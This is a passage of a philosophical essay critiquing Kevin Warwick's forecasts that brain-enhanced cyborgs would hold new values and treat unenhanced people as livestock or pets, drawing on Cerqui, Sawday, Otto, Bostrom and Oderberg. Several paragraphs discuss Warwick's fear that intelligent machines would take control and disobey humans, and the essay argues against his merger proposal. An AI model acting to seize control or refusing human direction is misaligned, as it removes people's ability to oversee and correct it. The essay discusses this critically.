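Values depend on the brain in some way, since brain damage can change them. But Warwick needs the stronger claim that a brain that is part machine would probably produce values unlike human ones. He offers no evidence for this, and he concedes in *Transhumanism* that human morals have mostly stayed the same despite existing technology. It is also hard to see why a gain in ability, such as faster arithmetic, would make someone care less about keeping promises.

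Thomas Blake argues in *Technological Transcendence*, which does not mention Warwick, that if cybernetic technology changed human nature, it could change what people ought to do. He reasons that ethics depends on a being's nature, as Aristotle held, and that nobody thinks a dog ought to behave as a human should.

Blake also considers an objection from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who doubts that a human can choose to become something else, because the virtues that give a human life its meaning might not be virtues in the new life. Blake answers, following Richard Volkman, that trying to exceed human limits is itself part of human nature.

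A different nature does not imply a different ethics as readily as Blake suggests. A dog has no human duties because it cannot understand them, but an implant that improved someone's memory would not remove that understanding. Kant held that morality binds every being that can reason, whether human or not. Blake is also asking which standards would apply to cyborgs, while Warwick predicts which standards they would hold. If cyborgs did stop caring about other people, they might be violating moral standards that still applied to them.

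*Cyborgs and moral identity* (Gillett, 2006) asks whether people whose brains depend on intelligent technology are machines or persons. Its abstract starts from neuroscience and medicine and does not mention Warwick. Gillett also draws on Aristotle, and he treats moral behaviour as part of a person's social and personal skills. This suggests that how someone responds to other people and whether she can reflect on what she has done are a better test of whether she is a person than the amount of machinery in her head.

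Gerdes gives Warwick's claim better support than he does. She suggests that people share an understanding of the good partly because they have similar bodies and similar vulnerabilities. Beings who no longer had these similarities might find it hard to agree on how to live together. This is plausible for someone who could not fall ill or be hurt, but it hardly applies to Warwick in 2002, because the wires coming out of his arm made him more vulnerable than usual.

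Barfield and Williams read John Locke as saying that a person's identity depends on psychological continuity. They suggest that an enhanced person's desires and character might come to reflect a new identity, and that artificial memories would radically alter a person's sense of identity. They may be right about memories, but a new sensory ability does not break the continuity, since Warwick could still remember his life before the operation and his reasons for having it.

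### Autonomy on a network

Warwick writes that someone wearing glasses remains autonomous even if the glasses contain a computer, but that linking the nervous system to a networked computer can compromise a person's autonomy. He asks whether it is acceptable for people to become "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network".

The risk is real, but being open to interference is different from having lost control. In the New York experiment, an intruder on the network could have sent Warwick false or painful pulses, and might have made his hand twitch, but could not have used an electrode in his arm to make him want something.

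This kind of interference does not require an implant either. Barfield and Williams describe an experiment at the University of Washington in which a researcher wore a cap that read his brain's electrical activity while he played a video game. When he imagined moving his right hand to fire a cannon, the equipment sent a signal to a magnetic coil over another person's head, and that person's finger pressed the space bar involuntarily. The equipment belongs in case 1 because nothing had entered either person's body, but it took more control away from its user than anything Warwick reported in 2002.

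Therapeutic implants carry the same risk. In 2013 Warwick imagined a stray radio signal reaching a patient's brain implant and making the patient commit murder, and asked who would be to blame. That patient would fall under case 3, in which Warwick later found no problem under normal circumstances.

Therapeutic devices can also increase autonomy. Warwick describes an "intelligent" stimulator that predicts a tremor several seconds ahead and prevents it. He says its job is to "out-think the human brain" and stop the brain from doing what it normally wants to do. Otto asks whether the device is really thinking. The description is also misleading because the patient does not want the tremor, and stopping it may let her hold a cup.

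### Warwick's own values in 2002

By his own definition, Warwick belonged to Homo technologicus for 96 days. His reports of that time describe new sensations, attachment to the equipment and excitement at the link with his wife, but no change in what he thought right or wrong. If his argument holds, the first signs of changed values ought to appear in those reports.

Before the operation, Warwick was keen to merge with computers. Otto cites a magazine article from 2000 in which Warwick set out the plan, and notes that three days before surgeons removed the array, he was looking forward to being a cyborg again. By September he was trying to help parents protect their children from abduction, a very ordinary human concern.

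This is only weak evidence against Warwick's theory. The array was in his arm, he had it for a short time, and a person whose values had shifted might not notice. A fair test would have needed someone else to question him and the people around him before, during and after the experiment. Still, he was the only enhanced person he could observe closely, and his reports don't support the theory.

### What people with brain implants report

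Patients' reports are better evidence. *Beyond Technologies of Electroencephalography-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the research, lists impulsiveness, gambling, hypersexuality and mania among the changes reported after brain implants. Some patients said they felt like a robot or "an electric doll", or as if they were under remote control.

These reports support Warwick's general idea that a device in the brain can affect character, and impulsiveness or gambling can change how someone treats their family. But the changes do not occur in every patient, and researchers are unsure what causes them. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can also lead to compulsive gambling, so the implant may not always be responsible. And a patient who starts gambling has acquired a familiar human vice, which is very different from acquiring the values of a new species.

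Six people with epilepsy who had an implant that warned them of seizures also gave mixed accounts in interviews. The device could strengthen a person's sense of self and control, or cause severe distress and a feeling of lost control. It recorded brain activity and gave advice but did not stimulate the brain. The information a device gives people may therefore change how they see themselves, and a device outside the body could have the same effect.

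Perceived changes in a patient's character matter a great deal to the people around them. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes an online survey in which Strohminger and Nichols found that people regard moral traits as the most integral part of a person's identity. The researchers then studied how relatives of patients with dementia and other degenerative diseases perceived changes in the patients' identity. Studies of implants could use the same approach, since relatives may notice a change that the patient misses.

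Nearly all the brain implants in use in 2025 and 2026 are medical. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a Medtronic deep brain stimulator that adjusts itself to a Parkinson's patient's brain signals. It is close to the intelligent device Warwick described. Other implants remain experimental. Neuralink's implant lets people with paralysis control a computer by thought, and in 2025 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned the brain signals of a man with motor neurone disease into audible speech almost immediately.

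Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, is paralysed and uses his implant to move a cursor. An article on the Madan website suggests that if the implant is not part of his mind, it is uncertain whether he truly owns his actions. This worry seems misplaced for a device that carries out what he intends, since someone who types a letter is responsible for it whether or not the keyboard is part of her mind.

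Enhancement is still mostly a prediction. A 2019 US Army report speculated that soldiers would control drones through brain–machine interfaces in the relatively near future, but *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* questions whether such forecasts will come true soon, or ever.

Self-adjusting stimulators are currently the nearest thing to a test of Warwick's argument, because a computer continuously helps regulate the patient's brain. Researchers could ask patients and their relatives about the patients' values before the operation and for several years afterwards, then compare the answers with those from similar patients who take only drugs.

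## The divide between enhanced and unenhanced people

Warwick, who wants to be enhanced himself, expects unenhanced people to fare badly if enhanced people come to hold different values. He told Scientific American that people who refuse implants will be "some sort of subspecies", much as cows are now. He uses "subspecies" to mean a group of lower rank, rather than in its biological sense of a distinct population within a species.

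### From apes to pets

Warwick set out the argument at length in *Re-Designing Humankind* (Cerqui and Warwick, 2008), a chapter he wrote with the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui. Cerqui and Warwick ask the reader to imagine belonging to a new breed, either cyborgs or intelligent machines, in a world that still contains many humans. The humans used to be in charge and are trying to destroy the new breed, so giving humans any power would be dangerous. To guess what the new breed would do, Cerqui and Warwick look at how humans treat other animals. People shoot apes, cage them, take away their habitat and would not want one as prime minister. They turn other animals into food and glue, and keep a few as pets.

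The comparison comes from Nietzsche, who wrote that man would be to the superman what the ape is to man, a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment. Warwick uses it much more harshly, to suggest that unenhanced people could be locked up, which doesn't follow from finding them embarrassing.

In *Homo Technologicus*, Warwick compared an unenhanced human to a cow instead of an ape. If a cow walked into a room full of people and mooed, they would not do what she wanted, but would remove her and soon kill her. He wrote that the same would happen to a human who walked into a room of enhanced people and objected to what they were doing. By 2020, in *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants*, he thought the best a human could hope for might be to become a superhuman's pet.

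### Whether intelligence decides how others are treated

Intelligence explains less about how people treat animals than Warwick supposes. Many people keep dogs and eat pigs, though pigs are at least as intelligent as dogs. People also do not cage babies or adults with severe learning disabilities. The law gives them extra protection because they are less able to look after themselves.

If Warwick replied that babies, unlike cows, are human, he would be implying that kinship matters more than intelligence, and enhanced people would still have unenhanced parents, friends and children. Warwick's own wife was unenhanced for most of the 96 days he had the array.

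The cow is also a poor stand-in for a person because she cannot explain her objection. Enhanced people who had grown up speaking a human language would understand an unenhanced person's objection. Warwick answers that enhanced people would not bother with speech. Yet in the same paper he describes a paralysed patient who used a brain implant to spell words letter by letter. This is slower than speech, and the device was meant to let other people know what the patient wanted.

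One of the chapter's examples counts against its conclusion. Cerqui and Warwick write that people in the UK hunted foxes for fun "until recently". Parliament banned hunting with dogs in England and Wales in 2004. Foxes were no more intelligent than before, but enough people had decided that the hunt was cruel. How more intelligent beings treat less intelligent ones therefore depends partly on their values, which can improve.

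This is limited comfort, because Britain still kills enormous numbers of animals for food, and people protect animals most readily when doing so requires little sacrifice. Even a well-kept dog depends on its owner's goodwill. Unenhanced people would have good reason to fear a society in which enhanced people held all the power, even if most of them were kind. The analogy supports a warning about unequal power, but we can't use it to predict what the powerful will choose to do.

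### Why Warwick would go ahead anyway

Warwick gives three reasons for going ahead: individual freedom, the difficulty of stopping other people, and the threat from machines.

The 2008 chapter raises the question of whether a person's freedom to choose their own destiny should be paramount. Warwick was more careful in 2020, when he wrote that one person's freedom must be balanced against its effect on the freedom of others. This is a reasonable principle, but he does not apply it to his forecast. Warwick was entitled to risk the use of his own hand, but if he really believes that enhanced people will treat the rest as livestock or pets, becoming one of them also puts others at risk without their consent. He writes that he would be happy with the situation as long as he was enhanced, and admits that those who remained ordinary humans might not be.

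He also doubts that a ban could hold, and asks how people who oppose progress would be able to prevent it. There is some evidence for this in his 2016 description of hobbyists who put implants into themselves, many without local anaesthetic. But putting a chip under the skin is far easier than placing electrodes in a brain, which takes a surgeon and an operating theatre. Warwick noted in *Upgrading Humans via Implants* in 2008 that each implantation needed ethical approval from the local hospital authority. A government that wanted to restrict brain enhancement could therefore start with that approval process. Rich customers might travel abroad for the operation, but even a ban with gaps would slow the spread of brain enhancement.

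Fear of machines is the oldest of the three reasons. Warwick's book *March of the Machines* (1997) predicted that intelligent machines would take control. In *Upgrading Humans*, the cultural historian Jonathan Sawday (2008) quotes Warwick asking why machines far more intelligent than people should listen when people try to bargain. Salon (1999) reported that Warwick expected computers to match or exceed human brains in power in 20 to 30 years, and that a possible takeover was one reason for his implant projects. He hoped to use machine intelligence to increase human brainpower. Twenty years later, in OpenMind's *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*, he still said that people would have to enhance themselves with AI, or the machines would make the decisions and humans "may not even be around".

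AI has advanced so much since 1997 that Warwick's fear of machines that won't obey humans should be taken seriously. It is also better founded than his fear of cyborgs, since a machine need not have human parents or a human upbringing. But merging with machines is a doubtful defence. The array in Warwick's arm did not make him more intelligent, and if a future implant did most of a person's thinking, it would be hard to say the person was in charge. Warwick needs to explain why a machine that would not obey a human would obey one connected to it.

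Merging would also protect only the people who merged. Cyborgs, rather than machines, would rule everyone else, and in Warwick's account they would treat them no better. A more direct response to dangerous machines is to control how companies build and use them, which would protect people without requiring brain surgery.

### The dispute with Daniela Cerqui

According to the bioethics teaching site BEEP, Cerqui worked with Warwick to make him aware of the social, ethical and philosophical issues his research raised. Their chapter sets out a disagreement that they did not resolve by working together.

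Warwick and Cerqui agree that *Homo sapiens* may disappear. They also agree that society depends so heavily on technology that giving it up is almost unthinkable, because most of the economy would collapse if the internet stopped working. Warwick concludes that people must merge with technology if they want a future, while Cerqui thinks humans should preserve themselves as a species and look for other options.

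Cerqui objects in particular to describing the merger as evolution. Some writers present it as the next step in a natural growth of complexity that began when single cells joined into larger organisms. She replies that humans can think and make plans, so whatever they build results from their choices. In her view, people use evolution to justify choices they have already made.

This is the best objection in the chapter, and it also applies to Warwick's suggestion in 2020 that the pursuit of progress is part of human nature and possibly even genetic. Even if people are born inventors, that gives them no reason to invent brain implants rather than safer computers. An urge also isn't good just because it is inherited.

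Cerqui also criticises engineers who regard their devices as neutral tools. She thinks they differ from Warwick only in degree, because anyone who works on faster internet access is pursuing the same goal as Warwick, who wants to connect his brain to it. She says users share the responsibility, including herself, since she uses a computer and a mobile phone. This argument goes too far, because someone can want faster broadband and still refuse an implant.

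Cerqui wants the future to be a collective choice that people reach by confronting each other's positions. Individual choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted. If implants helped some people at work, their colleagues might feel obliged to get them too, even if all of them would have preferred a world without implants. But a collective choice needs a procedure and some protection for whoever loses. Cerqui offers neither, so it is unclear what would happen to a minority who wanted to upgrade, or to a minority who did not.

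### The 2008 journal forum

Warwick gave a keynote talk at a London conference on nineteenth-century minds, bodies and machines. The journal *19* then published his paper, with replies from Sawday and Peter Otto, in its 2008 issue, *Minds, Bodies, Machines*. Warwick ended the paper by asking what the problem would be if humans were left behind as a subspecies, and whether an enhanced person would mind witnessing "the funeral of humankind".

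The issue's editors, Coleman and Fraser, describe Warwick in *Minds, Bodies, Machines* as mostly untroubled by the ethics of creating superhumans. His closing questions give that impression, but he also asks in his paper whether research should continue if it may leave people without implants subservient to those who have them.

Sawday hears "uncomfortable eugenicist undertones" in the talk of a subspecies. The remark is fair, because Warwick ranks people by ability and expects the higher group to displace the lower. But Sawday does not call Warwick a eugenicist, and it would be unfair to do so. Eugenics was a movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, which Warwick does not propose.

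Sawday also recalls Charles Darwin's horror on meeting the indigenous people of Tierra del Fuego, and wonders whether our distant descendants will feel the same disgust at the last ordinary humans. This is more useful than Warwick's comparison with a cow, because the people Darwin recoiled from were as human as he was, which shows that people can feel this kind of contempt for members of their own species.

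Sawday's main reply is that Warwick has asked the wrong question. Like Andy Clark, he holds that people have been fused with their tools since the first flint scraper, and he dismisses a battle between organic and artificial intelligence as a pseudo-Darwinian fantasy. This does little to ease the worry about a divide, because people with better tools have often conquered people with worse ones, and artificial intelligence, unlike a flint, can make its own decisions.

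Otto focuses on the gap between what Warwick did and what he predicts. Otto does not see how ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap lead to a better memory or to thinking in many dimensions. He is right, because each of these abilities would need its own discovery. Putting a memory into a brain, for example, is very different from sending pulses into an arm. Otto accepts that the research may help people who are paralysed or have lost a limb.

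He also traces Warwick's fight against the machines to comic-book superheroes. He may be right, but where the idea came from doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

Otto retells a story from Warwick's memoir about a Moscow psychiatric hospital, where eleven patients claimed after his 2002 operation that they too had received implants, and that these were doing strange things to their bodies. Otto thinks the implant symbolized to the patients how little control they had over their lives. The story reached Warwick through a journalist and may have been exaggerated in the retelling. But it suggests that, while Warwick thinks of what he could do with an implant, people with little power think first of what others could do to them through it.

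The same issue includes Jay Clayton's *Inherited Behaviour in Wilkie Collins's The Legacy of Cain*, which was not part of the forum and does not mention Warwick or implants. Clayton uses a Victorian novel about inherited character to argue that literary scholars should join the committees that shape science policy. He points out that scientists rarely control how other people interpret their findings. Otto welcomes the proposal but wants a larger role for the humanities. Warwick's work offers some support for Clayton. The story of the cow persuades because it is vivid, and someone trained to read stories may be quicker to notice that it contains no evidence.

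### Who would get the enhancements

In both 2016 and 2020, Warwick asked whether every human should have the right to be upgraded, and both times he left the question open. He then asked whether people who do not want an upgrade should be allowed to "defer", which means putting it off rather than refusing it.

When OpenMind asked Warwick about inequality in 2019, he said he did not know what to do about it. He recalled that Europeans had used superior technology to exploit other countries, and he suspected that people would use enhancement for financial and political gain. He said it would be nice to spread the technology around but doubted that this would happen. His answer is unusually frank for an advocate of enhancement. It is also a strong argument for setting rules on access before the devices go on sale, though he does not propose doing so.

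BEEP asked students to imagine life in 2020 if most rich people could have a wide range of neural implants. This had not happened by the end of 2020.

A right to be upgraded could mean that nobody may stop a person from buying an implant, which would help the rich most. It could instead mean that the state must provide one. A health service could hardly justify paying for a healthy person's ultrasonic sense while paralysed patients waited for treatment. But if most jobs came to require an implant, the case for public funding would resemble the case for free schools. Neither version would help people who did not want an implant. They would need laws against discrimination, and ways to work and vote without one.

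Some scholars would rather prevent the divide. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi propose treating human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. They fear that a new species would regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. Their prediction is very close to Warwick's, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Francis Fukuyama worries that enhancement would destroy the principle of equal dignity on which liberal democracy depends.

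These arguments are mainly about biotechnology rather than implants. Cerqui and Warwick report that the writer Mandosio considers cyborgs less dangerous than genetically altered people because a cyborg's changes are reversible and children do not inherit them. Cerqui and Warwick reject the distinction, but it matters for inequality because a child of enhanced parents would be born without an implant, so society would have a chance in every generation to share access more fairly. Rich parents could still buy implants for their children, as they now buy private schooling.

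### Nick Bostrom's case against bans

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), replies to Annas, Andrews and Isasi, and to Fukuyama. Bostrom is not replying to Warwick, but much of what he writes also applies to Warwick's prediction.

Bostrom points out that some group could always decide to enslave another. Laws and institutions prevent this, and they work even though people differ greatly in strength and intelligence. The tallest 90% of the population could join together and kill the shortest 10%, yet they do not. He also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species, and expects instead a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with people who have none.

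Warwick wrote in 2020 that superhumans would most likely have very different abilities from one another. If one person had a better memory and another had an extra sense, it would be hard to say which side each belonged to in a war.

In answer to Fukuyama, Bostrom argues that one group can gain moral status without another losing it. Western societies extended it to women, to men without property and to non-white people, while those who already had it kept it. They could extend it again to enhanced people.

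The example of height has a weakness, however, because being tall does not help people conspire. Warwick's enhanced people would communicate by thought, faster than anyone else and perhaps in secret, which would make it much easier for them to act together. Institutions also restrain powerful groups only while those groups cannot safely ignore them.

Warwick expects enhanced people to dominate the rest, who he says will end up as pets. Bostrom writes that anyone who intends to create, or become, a being capable of taking over the planet must first make sure that it has humane inclinations. Warwick's project, as he describes it, would fail this test. Bostrom would also let a liberal democracy limit people's freedom to modify themselves when someone abuses that freedom to harm others. Warwick should stop making his forecast if it is unsound. If it is sound, it justifies restrictions, so he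 cannot easily keep both the forecast and his appeal to individual freedom.

Bostrom accepts that unfairness and discrimination could become serious problems. He reports that transhumanists, who favour using technology to improve human nature, want enhancements to be widely available and would address social problems with social remedies. This position is sensible but incomplete. The hard part is deciding who pays, and remedies are easier to pass before a powerful group has an interest in blocking them.

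### Whether a superhuman species is possible

David Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, argues that no species with bodies could be genuinely superhuman, though he accepts that technology might give humans greater abilities. He names Lee Silver, David Chalmers, John Harris and Hans Moravec, but not Warwick, among those who think a new species is possible or expect one.

Oderberg classifies living things by their appearance, structure and characteristic function. He considers genes only for what they do and ignores ancestry, just as chemists do not classify hydrogen by when it formed after the Big Bang. He combines this with an analysis of what is essential to being human and concludes that a superhuman species is impossible in principle.

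By Oderberg's criteria, Warwick in 2002 was plainly a human with hardware implanted in his arm. The future being Warwick imagines is a harder case. It would communicate by thought and might have a building or a vehicle as part of its body. Its structure and function would be very unlike ours, so whether it counts as human depends on Oderberg's account of the human essence.

Even if he is right, ordinary people would be no safer. Slave owners belonged to the same species as the people they enslaved.
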